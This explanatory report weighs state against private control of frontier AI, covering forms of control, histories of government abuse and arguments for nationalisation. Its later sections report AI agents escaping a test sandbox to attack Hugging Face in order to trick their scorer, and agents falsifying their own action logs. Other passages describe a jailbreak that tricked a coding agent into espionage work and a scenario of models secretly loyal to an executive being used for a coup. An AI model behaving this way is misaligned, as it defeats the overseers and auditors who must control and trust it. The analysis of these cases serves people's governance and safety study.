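# Governments as a Source of AI Risk: War, Surveillance and Abuse of Power under State Control of Frontier AI

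## What state control of frontier AI means and what the objection to it says

Some people want governments to control the most capable AI systems. Critics object that this would give a dangerous capability to governments that already have armies, police forces and secrecy laws, and have misused them before. In the critics' view, the main danger is AI that obeys officials who intend to abuse their power.

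Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the organisations that build them. A few firms in the United States and China produce these models, and the two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind them, as Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Most of the leading developers are American, so most of the evidence about state control comes from the United States.

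The lead in frontier AI also changes quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written by a former technical employee of one such company under the name jhallard, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as the leading labs in early 2026, trading places within weeks. If a government forced a lab to hand over a single model, competitors would overtake that model within about three months. Lasting control of frontier AI therefore requires control over an organisation and the people in it, which is harder to get than a copy of a model.

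### Misuse and misalignment

State misuse occurs when officials use AI for repression, unlawful surveillance, aggression or keeping power, and the AI works as its operators intend. In misalignment, the AI does something that nobody wants, including its operators.

Two recent incidents show the difference between misuse and AI behaviour that the operators did not want. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into believing it was doing defensive security testing, then had it do an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. This was misuse because the agent was doing the work its operators had set it. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running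 with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was sealed, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do.

Misalignment and misuse by an operator are not always easy to tell apart. Woodward and Rogoyski dislike the common description of the OpenAI models as having gone rogue. They point out that the models had instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the humans in charge failed to enforce any boundary. The distinction still matters because the two problems call for different remedies. Research that makes AI follow its operators more faithfully reduces misalignment, but it does nothing about an operator with bad aims and may make that operator more effective.

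The espionage case also shows that a state can misuse frontier AI without controlling the company that makes it. The objection therefore depends on showing that state control would make matters worse. The case offers one reason to think it would. Anthropic was monitoring its own system, caught the campaign and published what it found, whereas a government running its own model for its own purposes would have no outside supplier to do this.

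### Five rungs of control

State control means any arrangement in which a government decides how frontier AI is built or used. It comes in degrees, and the word "nationalization" describes only a few of them.

Ordinary regulation gives the government the least control. President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, now defunct, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters with the government. President Trump's order of June 2026 rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day channel through which the government can test a model before release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect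 this access anyway. Such rules fall just short of state control in the strict sense, because officials can examine a model but the company still decides what to build and whom to sell it to.

Procurement terms are the conditions a government sets as a buyer. The law firm Akin Gump's briefing *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes one from July 2025, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. A developer can refuse such terms and lose the sale, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 put that freedom in doubt.

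Soft nationalization is government control gained through contracts, security rules, licences and pressure, without taking ownership. The levers are many, and The Cairo Review arranges them in three stages:

- **Visibility.** Developers must report on their models and computing clusters, submit to evaluations and disclose incidents.
- **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over who may use a model, which high-risk capabilities a developer may deploy, and whether it may release the model's weights, the files that anyone would need to run a copy.
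- **Operational integration.** The developer runs classified projects, comes to depend on defence and intelligence contracts, and gets priority access to chips and electricity.

Governments can also require security clearances for researchers, or take a golden share, which carries a veto over a company's major decisions. As jhallard observes, officials can also influence developers indirectly by pressing chip suppliers to change delivery schedules or grid operators to favour the more compliant lab. They can rescue a lab in financial trouble and ask for board seats in return. Many of these measures are individually familiar from other regulated industries, but they amount to soft nationalization when officials combine enough of them to determine what the developer does.

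The clearest instance so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Customers in allied countries, including governments, lost access without notice, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that these customers had no redress under their contracts. The government believed that somebody had found a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. It offered no specifics, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The restriction was temporary, but the government had taken a commercial product off the world market without buying any shares in the company.

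A centralised project is a single government-led programme that does all frontier AI development in a country or alliance. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) stresses that the US government controlled nuclear technology from its inception, whereas private developers built AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a way to move from private development to a single project, beginning with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. If that went well, private developers would join it, and chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. There would be no formal ban on training models elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that this would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps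 one, but adds that rising costs may concentrate the industry anyway.

Full state ownership is the strongest form of control, and no leading developer is fully state-owned. Most current proposals go no further than part-ownership. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a 50% stake, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated 5%. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn does mention "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning and sees no takeover in prospect, which seems right given the legal and financial obstacles to seizing companies of this size.

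### Why the objection grows stronger up the ladder

Each step up in state control tends to remove someone who could refuse. When a government regulates, the company stands between officials and the model, with its own lawyers, staff and reputation. When a government buys a model on its own terms, it decides only how it will use the model itself, and everyone else can still buy it. Soft nationalization lets officials also decide what other people may use. In a centralised project, there may be no rival developer left to offer citizens, courts or opposition parties anything comparable. Outright state ownership removes the company as a separate party.

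However, the risk does not rise steadily with the degree of state control. A centralised project or a buyout would probably need legislation and a great deal of public money, which would mean an open political fight. Pressuring a private company takes much less. The Cairo Review finds that in the Fable 5 affair, labs, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision, with no settled procedure for resolving disagreements. An official with bad intentions might well prefer such an informal arrangement to formal ownership, which makes clear who is responsible.

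Coercion may also destroy what the government wants to control. jhallard describes a hypothetical case in which officials compel Anthropic to remove refusals from a model. Work slows, a few senior researchers leave, investors start to factor in political risk, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. The government steps in with guarantees and ends up in charge of a lab that has fallen behind. If this is what would happen, state control is partly self-defeating, and its critics have somewhat less to fear.

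However, this thought experiment is about one unwilling company with healthy rivals, and it gives only limited reassurance. A centralised project might leave no competitor for the frontier to move to. Some abuses also don't need the best model. jhallard grants that an older system is good enough for some military purposes, and the same may be true of much routine surveillance.

A government can control an AI company without owning it. The June directive gave Washington such control, and China offers a larger example. Beijing steers its AI companies through registration rules, procurement, party channels and the allocation of computing power, and The Cairo Review argues that this is why it has little need to seize them. Owning shares does not guarantee control, however. The US government has taken stakes in the technology companies Intel and IBM, as Stan notes, but a small shareholding does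 not by itself let officials decide how anyone uses a product.

One contributor to the discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that, in general, owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and adds that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. "Soft" nationalization more commonly means control without ownership, and this report uses it that way, but R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. The label matters less to the objection than who can decide what a model does and who can refuse.

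### How things stand in late 2026

In December 2026 the leading American developers are private companies, and governments are among their large customers. The Pentagon and US intelligence agencies use their models. In June there were reports that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. On the ladder, the United States is firmly on the procurement rung and has tried to use the tools of soft nationalization at least once.

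Its main safety arrangement with the industry involves less state control than any of this. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee them all.

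The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

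The accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the White House published dates agreed with the six companies (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then, a weaker commitment than the others. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments remain voluntary, and Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies may define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

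Even full compliance would leave this objection largely unanswered, because the four layers are checks on companies and on what their models do. In Mascellino's account, they include no check on what a government does with a model after buying it.

### Three positions

People who disagree about state control of frontier AI fall roughly into three camps. One thinks the technology is more dangerous under state control than under private control. R Street Institute belongs to this camp in that it rejects government control in every form, but much of its argument is about competition, while the objection examined here is mainly about force, surveillance and the ability to keep power. Another camp thinks private control is more dangerous, and some of its members would nationalise the companies.

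The remaining camp would not trust any single actor with control of frontier AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for what governance theorists call a polycentric arrangement, in which several partly independent centres each have their own means of control and monitor one another. It starts from the fact that no organisation today controls the whole chain from computing power through models to their deployment. A centralised project would come close to controlling all of it.

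Much of the disagreement is about facts and law. Would AI free a ruler from needing the loyalty of soldiers and officials? How much would it add to surveillance, or to the risk of war? Can constitutional law limit how a state uses AI, even when a programme is secret? Can a private company restrain a state at all? The following sections set out the three positions and then examine these questions in turn.

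## The case that governments are the more dangerous holders of advanced AI

People who fear state control of AI more than private control usually begin with the powers that governments have and companies lack. They claim that even if officials are no worse as people than executives, a government can do more harm with the same model, and the victims have fewer ways to stop it.

### The argument in steps

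Four premises describe governments as they already are, and a fifth adds AI:

1. Only governments may lawfully arrest, imprison and kill people on a large scale.
2. People cannot easily leave a state. A dissatisfied customer can cancel a subscription, but a dissatisfied citizen has to emigrate, and some other government has to let them in.
3. Governments can classify what they do, and they can often claim legal immunity when somebody sues.
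4. Governments have armed rivals, which gives them a reason to build weapons and surveillance systems that they might otherwise do without.
5. AI increases the effect of all of these.
6. The same AI capability is therefore more dangerous under a government's control than under a company's.

The argument depends most on the premise about AI, because the other premises were true long before language models existed. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives reasons to accept it. The essay is about AI much stronger than today's, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Autocrats today can be only as cruel as the people carrying out their orders will accept, and Amodei thinks AI would remove this limit. An AI able to read most of the world's messages could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Such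 tools need few operators, so a government could use them with fewer people knowing. Since each generation of AI can help design the next, a country that falls behind may never catch up, which gives governments a strong reason to race.

However, these premises include a government's powers but not the restraints on it. Democratic governments answer to voters, courts and a constitution in ways that companies do not. The conclusion that governments are more dangerous follows only if those restraints fail often or badly enough to outweigh this advantage.

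### Thierer and Amodei

In a June 2026 piece for the R Street Institute, a think tank, Adam Thierer made a free-market version of the case. He worries that if officials can reward and punish AI companies, the companies will put their effort into pleasing officials, and officials will come to protect the companies they depend on. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board in the late 1970s, and Kahn concluded that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would work.

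Thierer also fears for free speech, since officials who influence how models answer would also influence what people learn from them. He points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' comments about President Trump. He also cites US Steel, where the administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant. The steel case is hardly repression, but it shows how officials can use limited legal rights over a company for a political purpose. Thierer quotes a stronger warning from Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, who thinks a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

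Thierer's alternative to state control depends on lasting competition. If only three or four companies can afford to train frontier models, citizens will have fewer independent sources to turn to than he hopes.

Amodei is more concerned with force and repression. Among the possible culprits, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He considers each one's access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression. Companies have plenty of access, but Amodei says they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". It would therefore be illegal, or at least very suspicious, for a company to build much of what an AI autocracy would require. He does think a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

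Despite this ranking, Amodei supports arming democratic governments with AI against autocracies. He would have them use it for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, because he fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

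In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, which puts him close to those who would divide control. He also proposed letting the government block the release of dangerous models, modeled on aviation safety. Thierer, who shares his fear of government power, dislikes this kind of review and licensing.

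Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also has a stake in the answer. Ranking companies last supports leaving AI in private hands, and his call to stop selling chips to China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He concedes that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from AI companies. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps the US immigration service track migrants. But his ranking also conflicts with some of his business interests, since it lists democratic governments, which are among Anthropic's customers, as the second-greatest threat.

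### Killing by governments

The largest body of evidence against governments is their record of killing people. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of his 1994 book *Death by Government*, that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. He used "democide" to mean the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents, including deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines. By his count, about 38.5 million people died in battle over the same period.

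Rummel based the total on more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, and he acknowledged that the true figure could be near 360 million. He later raised his estimate. A web page also called *20th Century Democide* gives 262 million for the whole century, after adding 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958–62 and 50 million in European and other colonies.

Other scholars have disputed Rummel's sources and method. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, found that his figures for communist Yugoslavia rested largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased writers. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. Dulić showed why this fails when the high and low figures are far apart, and demographic research suggested that Rummel's middle estimate was much too high. Rummel objected, and Dulić (2004), in *A Reply to Rummel*, answered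 that Rummel had avoided the central criticism, which was about his sources.

Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, also complained that Rummel almost always leaned towards the highest guesses. In a 2017 assessment of his work she was more forgiving, because few killers keep accurate counts and nobody can collect flawless data on a global scale. Her own sources had given between 1.9 million and 3 million deaths in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and she had to revise her figures after a CIA demographic study suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

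The case against governments holds even if Rummel's estimate is much too high. Half of his original total would still be about 85 million people, more than twice his figure for deaths in battle. However, Rummel set out to count killing by governments and by rebels or warlords who ruled territory, so his totals cannot show how companies would behave with the same means.

### Two American programmes

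Abuses by democratic governments are closer to what critics of state control have in mind. The US Army spied on American civilians through a programme called CONUS Intel. The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) reports that it began in 1965 and expanded mainly after the 1967 riots. Former agents told a Senate subcommittee that 1,500 plainclothes agents had watched peace marches, party conventions and a church youth group, according to UPI's *Ex-agents describe spying on civilians* (1971).

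The Army kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. The real number may be higher. A single headquarters in Texas held the equivalent of 100,000 file cards, according to a history of the Army's domestic role quoted by Free Government Information. In one absurd case, agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they suspected that a dissident might be there.

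Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, exposed the programme in *The Washington Monthly* in January 1970. According to Common Dreams (2020), *The New York Times* had declined his article, but forty-one other newspapers carried it after publication. The Army first denied the allegations, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*. Senator Sam Ervin opened hearings in February 1971 and eventually recommended that the Army stop reporting on activities such as signing petitions and attending peaceful meetings. According to the Church Committee, the Army created its files between the mid-1960s and 1971.

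Besides watching people, the FBI tried to disrupt groups it considered a threat to the social order, under a program called COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"). The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 approved actions between 1956 and 1971. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and contacted employers to get people fired. They also falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which exposed them to attack. The official in charge of one section told the committee that nobody had died as a result, as far as he knew, and that this "just happened that way". The FBI also sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a demand that he kill himself.

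This happened in a country with elections, independent courts and a free press. Several attorneys general, presidential advisers and members of Congress received hints about parts of COINTELPRO, but the Church Committee found no record that any of them asked to know more. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing. Another said that he could not, politically, have stopped it. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, let agencies gather political intelligence.

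The FBI's programmes came to light because private citizens broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 to steal its records. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute explains that their organiser thought theft was the only way to prove that the FBI was spying unlawfully on opponents of the Vietnam War. The FBI ended the programmes that year under the threat of public exposure.

These cases support the premise about secrecy especially well. The Church Committee contrasted them with earlier abuses, such as the internment of 120,000 Japanese-Americans, which the government had carried out openly and the victims could at least challenge in court. A person whose marriage or career collapsed because of an anonymous FBI letter might never suspect the cause. The two programmes became public because a former officer talked and some citizens committed a crime. If software did the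 work of 1,500 agents, far fewer people would be in a position to expose the surveillance, as Pyle did.

### How far the record applies to democracies

Dictatorships did most of the killing in Rummel's figures. Communist governments and Nazi Germany account for 84 per cent of the deaths he attributes to the fifteen worst regimes. He estimates that democracies' killing of unarmed people made up about one per cent of the century's deaths from war and democide combined. Rummel concluded that unchecked power kills, which is a narrower claim than that governments are dangerous. His global total is therefore not a measure of what an American or European government would do with AI.

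Rummel's explanation for the difference is that in a democracy, churches, unions, companies, parties and newspapers pull officials in different directions, and somebody is likely to leak a plan for mass murder. If he is right, state control of AI is most dangerous where it weakens those independent groups. A centralised project would weaken them far more than a contract with one of several competing companies.

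The division between democracies and dictatorships is also less sharp than Rummel made it. Harff treats a regime's power as a condition that permits mass killing, and looks for the causes in other factors, such as ideology, civil war and abrupt changes of government. Saudi Arabia is highly authoritarian, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. In 1989–90, democratic Sri Lanka sent military squads to hunt down members and suspected supporters of a rebel party, and between 13,000 and 30,000 people died. Democracies are therefore not safe from mass killing, but Harff's statistical work did find a large difference. When other risk factors were present, state failure was three and a half times more likely to lead to mass killing under an autocracy than under a democracy.

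Democratic restraints also protect citizens better than foreigners. Almost all the killing that Rummel attributes to democracies took place abroad during wars, much of it through the bombing of cities, and he says officials hid it from the public. The British government told the House of Commons that its bombers were attacking military targets when its policy was to hit working-class homes. Rummel estimated the democracies' share at one per cent before he added 50 million colonial deaths. Several colonial powers had elected parliaments at home, so the share may be larger.

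Defenders of the case against governments also reply that a democracy may not remain one. Germany was a democracy until 1933, and Rummel attributes almost 21 million deaths to the government that followed. Amodei thinks safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on the population are already eroding in some democracies. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) notes that President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities in 2025 to police protests. The reforms of the 1970s did not end secret domestic surveillance, since the National Security Agency later collected Americans' telephone records in bulk.

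A government's AI capability can also outlast the people who built it and the rules they attached to it. Models go out of date within months, but the data, classified networks and trained staff remain for the next administration. According to Just Security, President Biden issued a memorandum in 2024 with safeguards for the use of AI in national security. President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The replacement for the memorandum requires such use to respect civil liberties but doesn't specify how agencies should ensure this. Anyone deciding whether to give a government frontier AI therefore has to consider future administrations too.

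This reply makes democracies' better record less reassuring, but it also weakens the case for private control. An authoritarian government could seize AI companies or threaten them into cooperating, and the licensing order against Anthropic in June showed how quickly officials can act. Private control would still make a future dictator's task slower and more visible, because he would first have to take over organisations whose staff might refuse or leave.

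## The case that private control is worse

If governments do not control frontier AI, the people who run AI companies do. Voters did not elect these executives and cannot remove them. They answer mainly to investors, who want growth and profit. The US Constitution's protections for speech, privacy and fair treatment restrain the government and mostly do not apply to private companies. A company that reads its users' conversations may break a statute or a contract, but it rarely violates a constitutional right.

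A democratic state has to publish its laws, defend its actions in court and hold elections. These safeguards failed for years during the FBI's COINTELPRO program, but a Senate committee eventually published the details, and Americans could vote out the politicians who had ignored the abuses. People who find private control more dangerous add that company leaders might use their AI to seize power.

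### Who wants public control, and why

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control, and wants the US government to confiscate the AI companies. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But the bill supports his broader complaint about private power, since a company was proposing the standard by which officials would judge its products.

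Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing, and called the matter "a sovereignty question". The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so the owners would have obvious grounds to challenge a confiscation in court.

Ackerman had already suggested a legal route in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. The government would wait until the companies ran short of money, then use the Defense Production Act to impose contract terms close to confiscation. He admits that the law might not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel industry in 1952, and the next year Congress declined to renew the president's power to requisition property.

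Ackerman's plan depends on broad presidential power, and he imagines the military having operational control of the data centres. He hopes socialists will use these powers, but whoever won the next election would inherit them.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) focuses more on incentives. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders observe that the founders of both companies feared corporate AI development and then gave in to the same market pressures. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, likewise accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. Schneier and Sanders would turn the companies' research into public agencies overseen by Congress and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities, but only if the companies failed in the financial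 markets. They do not discuss what the police or the army might ask of a government-owned lab.

Even Altman has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

The research organisation Forethought prefers governments for a very different reason. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI began improving AI so quickly that the first project to build AGI ended up far ahead of everyone else. That project might be able to raise its own army, disarm other countries and stop rivals from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, and its internal rules would determine who governed.

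Forethought thinks a company's rules are badly suited to governing political power. The AI would probably obey either the chief executive or the company's board and shareholders. If it obeyed the chief executive, he or she would be close to a dictator. If it obeyed the board and shareholders, the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board, and even a board that kept control would represent only a small fraction of society. Democracies at least have experience of governing political power. Forethought would prefer several democracies to run the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years.

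However, Forethought concedes that a company is less likely than a government project to become a world government in the first place. The company's government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent any project from gaining so much power could see this as a reason to leave AGI with companies. Forethought replies that the government would probably step in anyway, in haste and without its allies. Forethought describes its conclusions as weakly held and does not claim that government leadership would be better overall.

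These arguments also depend on different facts. Ackerman objects to who owns AI companies today, and he would still object if AI improved slowly. Forethought's argument applies only if one project gains a lead that nobody can close. In early 2026 the leading labs were still overtaking one another within weeks.

### Secret loyalty

A company has no soldiers, so its leaders would need another way to take power by force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes one that relies on secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent owner.

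The process would begin inside the company. As AI systems take over AI research, fewer human engineers see how the company trains its models. The chief executive tells these systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation. This first step is the hardest, because remaining staff or other models might notice and object. Each compromised generation then helps build the same allegiance into its successor. Eventually the government and the armed forces buy these models, or equipment the models designed. The systems pass their security tests and work normally until the executive attempts a coup.

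Davidson told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a coup could succeed with only a tenth of the military's AI systems secretly loyal to the executive, if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties because they already direct the development of the models. They can decide which staff to replace with AI and who may see the most capable systems. A foreign spy or a government official would first have to gain access to that work. Davidson also sees few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies, and expects many of them to want more influence. He cites Elon Musk, who he says altered the instructions of the chatbot Grok to promote political views that Musk likes.

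However, the same reasoning applies to whoever runs an AI project, including a public one. Davidson and colleagues note that senior officials could effectively become project executives if the government took enough control of development. In their fictional example, the director of a US government project makes the military's new systems secretly loyal to himself, then has combat robots surround the White House. Nationalisation would therefore change who could plant a secret loyalty without removing the danger. If it left only one project, secret loyalties would also be harder to detect, because nobody outside would have comparable expertise.

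To detect a secret loyalty, auditors would need to test the model in a very wide range of situations, study its internal activity, and inspect its training data and training code. They would also need AI tools nearly as capable as the company's own. Davidson suggests separating the staff who train a model from those who test it, so that the trainers can't teach it to pass the tests. A company that kept its old models would risk someone exposing the loyalty years later with a better test.

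Researchers have already built simple models with hidden aims. Davidson and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", which conceal a goal until they can act on it, but judged in April 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only query the model and could not see its internals or training data. The experiment suggests that auditors can find a hidden aim, at least in today's models, when a company gives them enough access.

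A secret loyalty would be harder to build than the backdoors researchers usually study, which change a model's behavior only on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would have to promote somebody's interests in situations nobody had anticipated. Experiments have shown that parts of this are possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated all of it.

### How companies have behaved

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, provides better evidence about how companies manage their systems today. OpenAI was testing its agents on computer-security problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents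 that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI did not learn that its agents had done this until about a week later. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

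According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most to drive the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Rules that require a government test only before release would therefore not have covered it.

Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have to rely on similar records, although nobody had planted one in these agents.

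The break-in is evidence of poor supervision, and it does not show that OpenAI's leaders wanted power. A government lab could have made the same mistakes. But the break-in still weakens the case for trusting companies to control what they build.

The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company chose the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It admits that it made some judgement calls in drafting out of concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. The White House Accord would make outside auditors more common, but it is also voluntary.

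On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

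Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. If he is right, OpenAI has a partial defence, but the public also has more reason to worry about private control.

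A company can abandon a voluntary safety promise whenever keeping it becomes too expensive, and a lab that pauses training while its rivals continue may fall behind them within months. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

### Armies, rivals and courts

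People who prefer private control reply that companies have no armies, compete with one another, and can be sued and regulated. Their point about armies is the strongest. Davidson thinks a corporate coup would be technically harder than one by a president, who could openly demand obedient military AI and claim the legal authority to have it. A chief executive would have to make military AI loyal in secret. That loyalty would have to be built into hundreds of specialised systems without being detected by contractors and security staff who were already looking for foreign sabotage.

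This protection weakens as armed forces come to depend on the companies' models. A model secretly loyal to a company executive could turn the state's own weapons against it, so the executive would not need a private army. The remaining protection would depend on how the military bought and tested its AI.

Davidson told Filan that having even two independent labs would reduce the risk considerably, because each could audit the other's models. The military could also let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut it down, so that compromising one supplier would not be enough to take control of the robot.

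But there may not always be several labs of similar strength. Davidson and colleagues note that the cost of developing a frontier model has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer and fewer organisations can afford it. They also cite Davidson's estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance that four months of software improvements would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A lab with a four-month lead could then have models that its rivals could not audit.

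Davidson and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side. By one count, only four groups trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. They still think the number of such groups is more likely to fall. Even if competition lasts, it harms safety because it gives every lab a reason not to pause.

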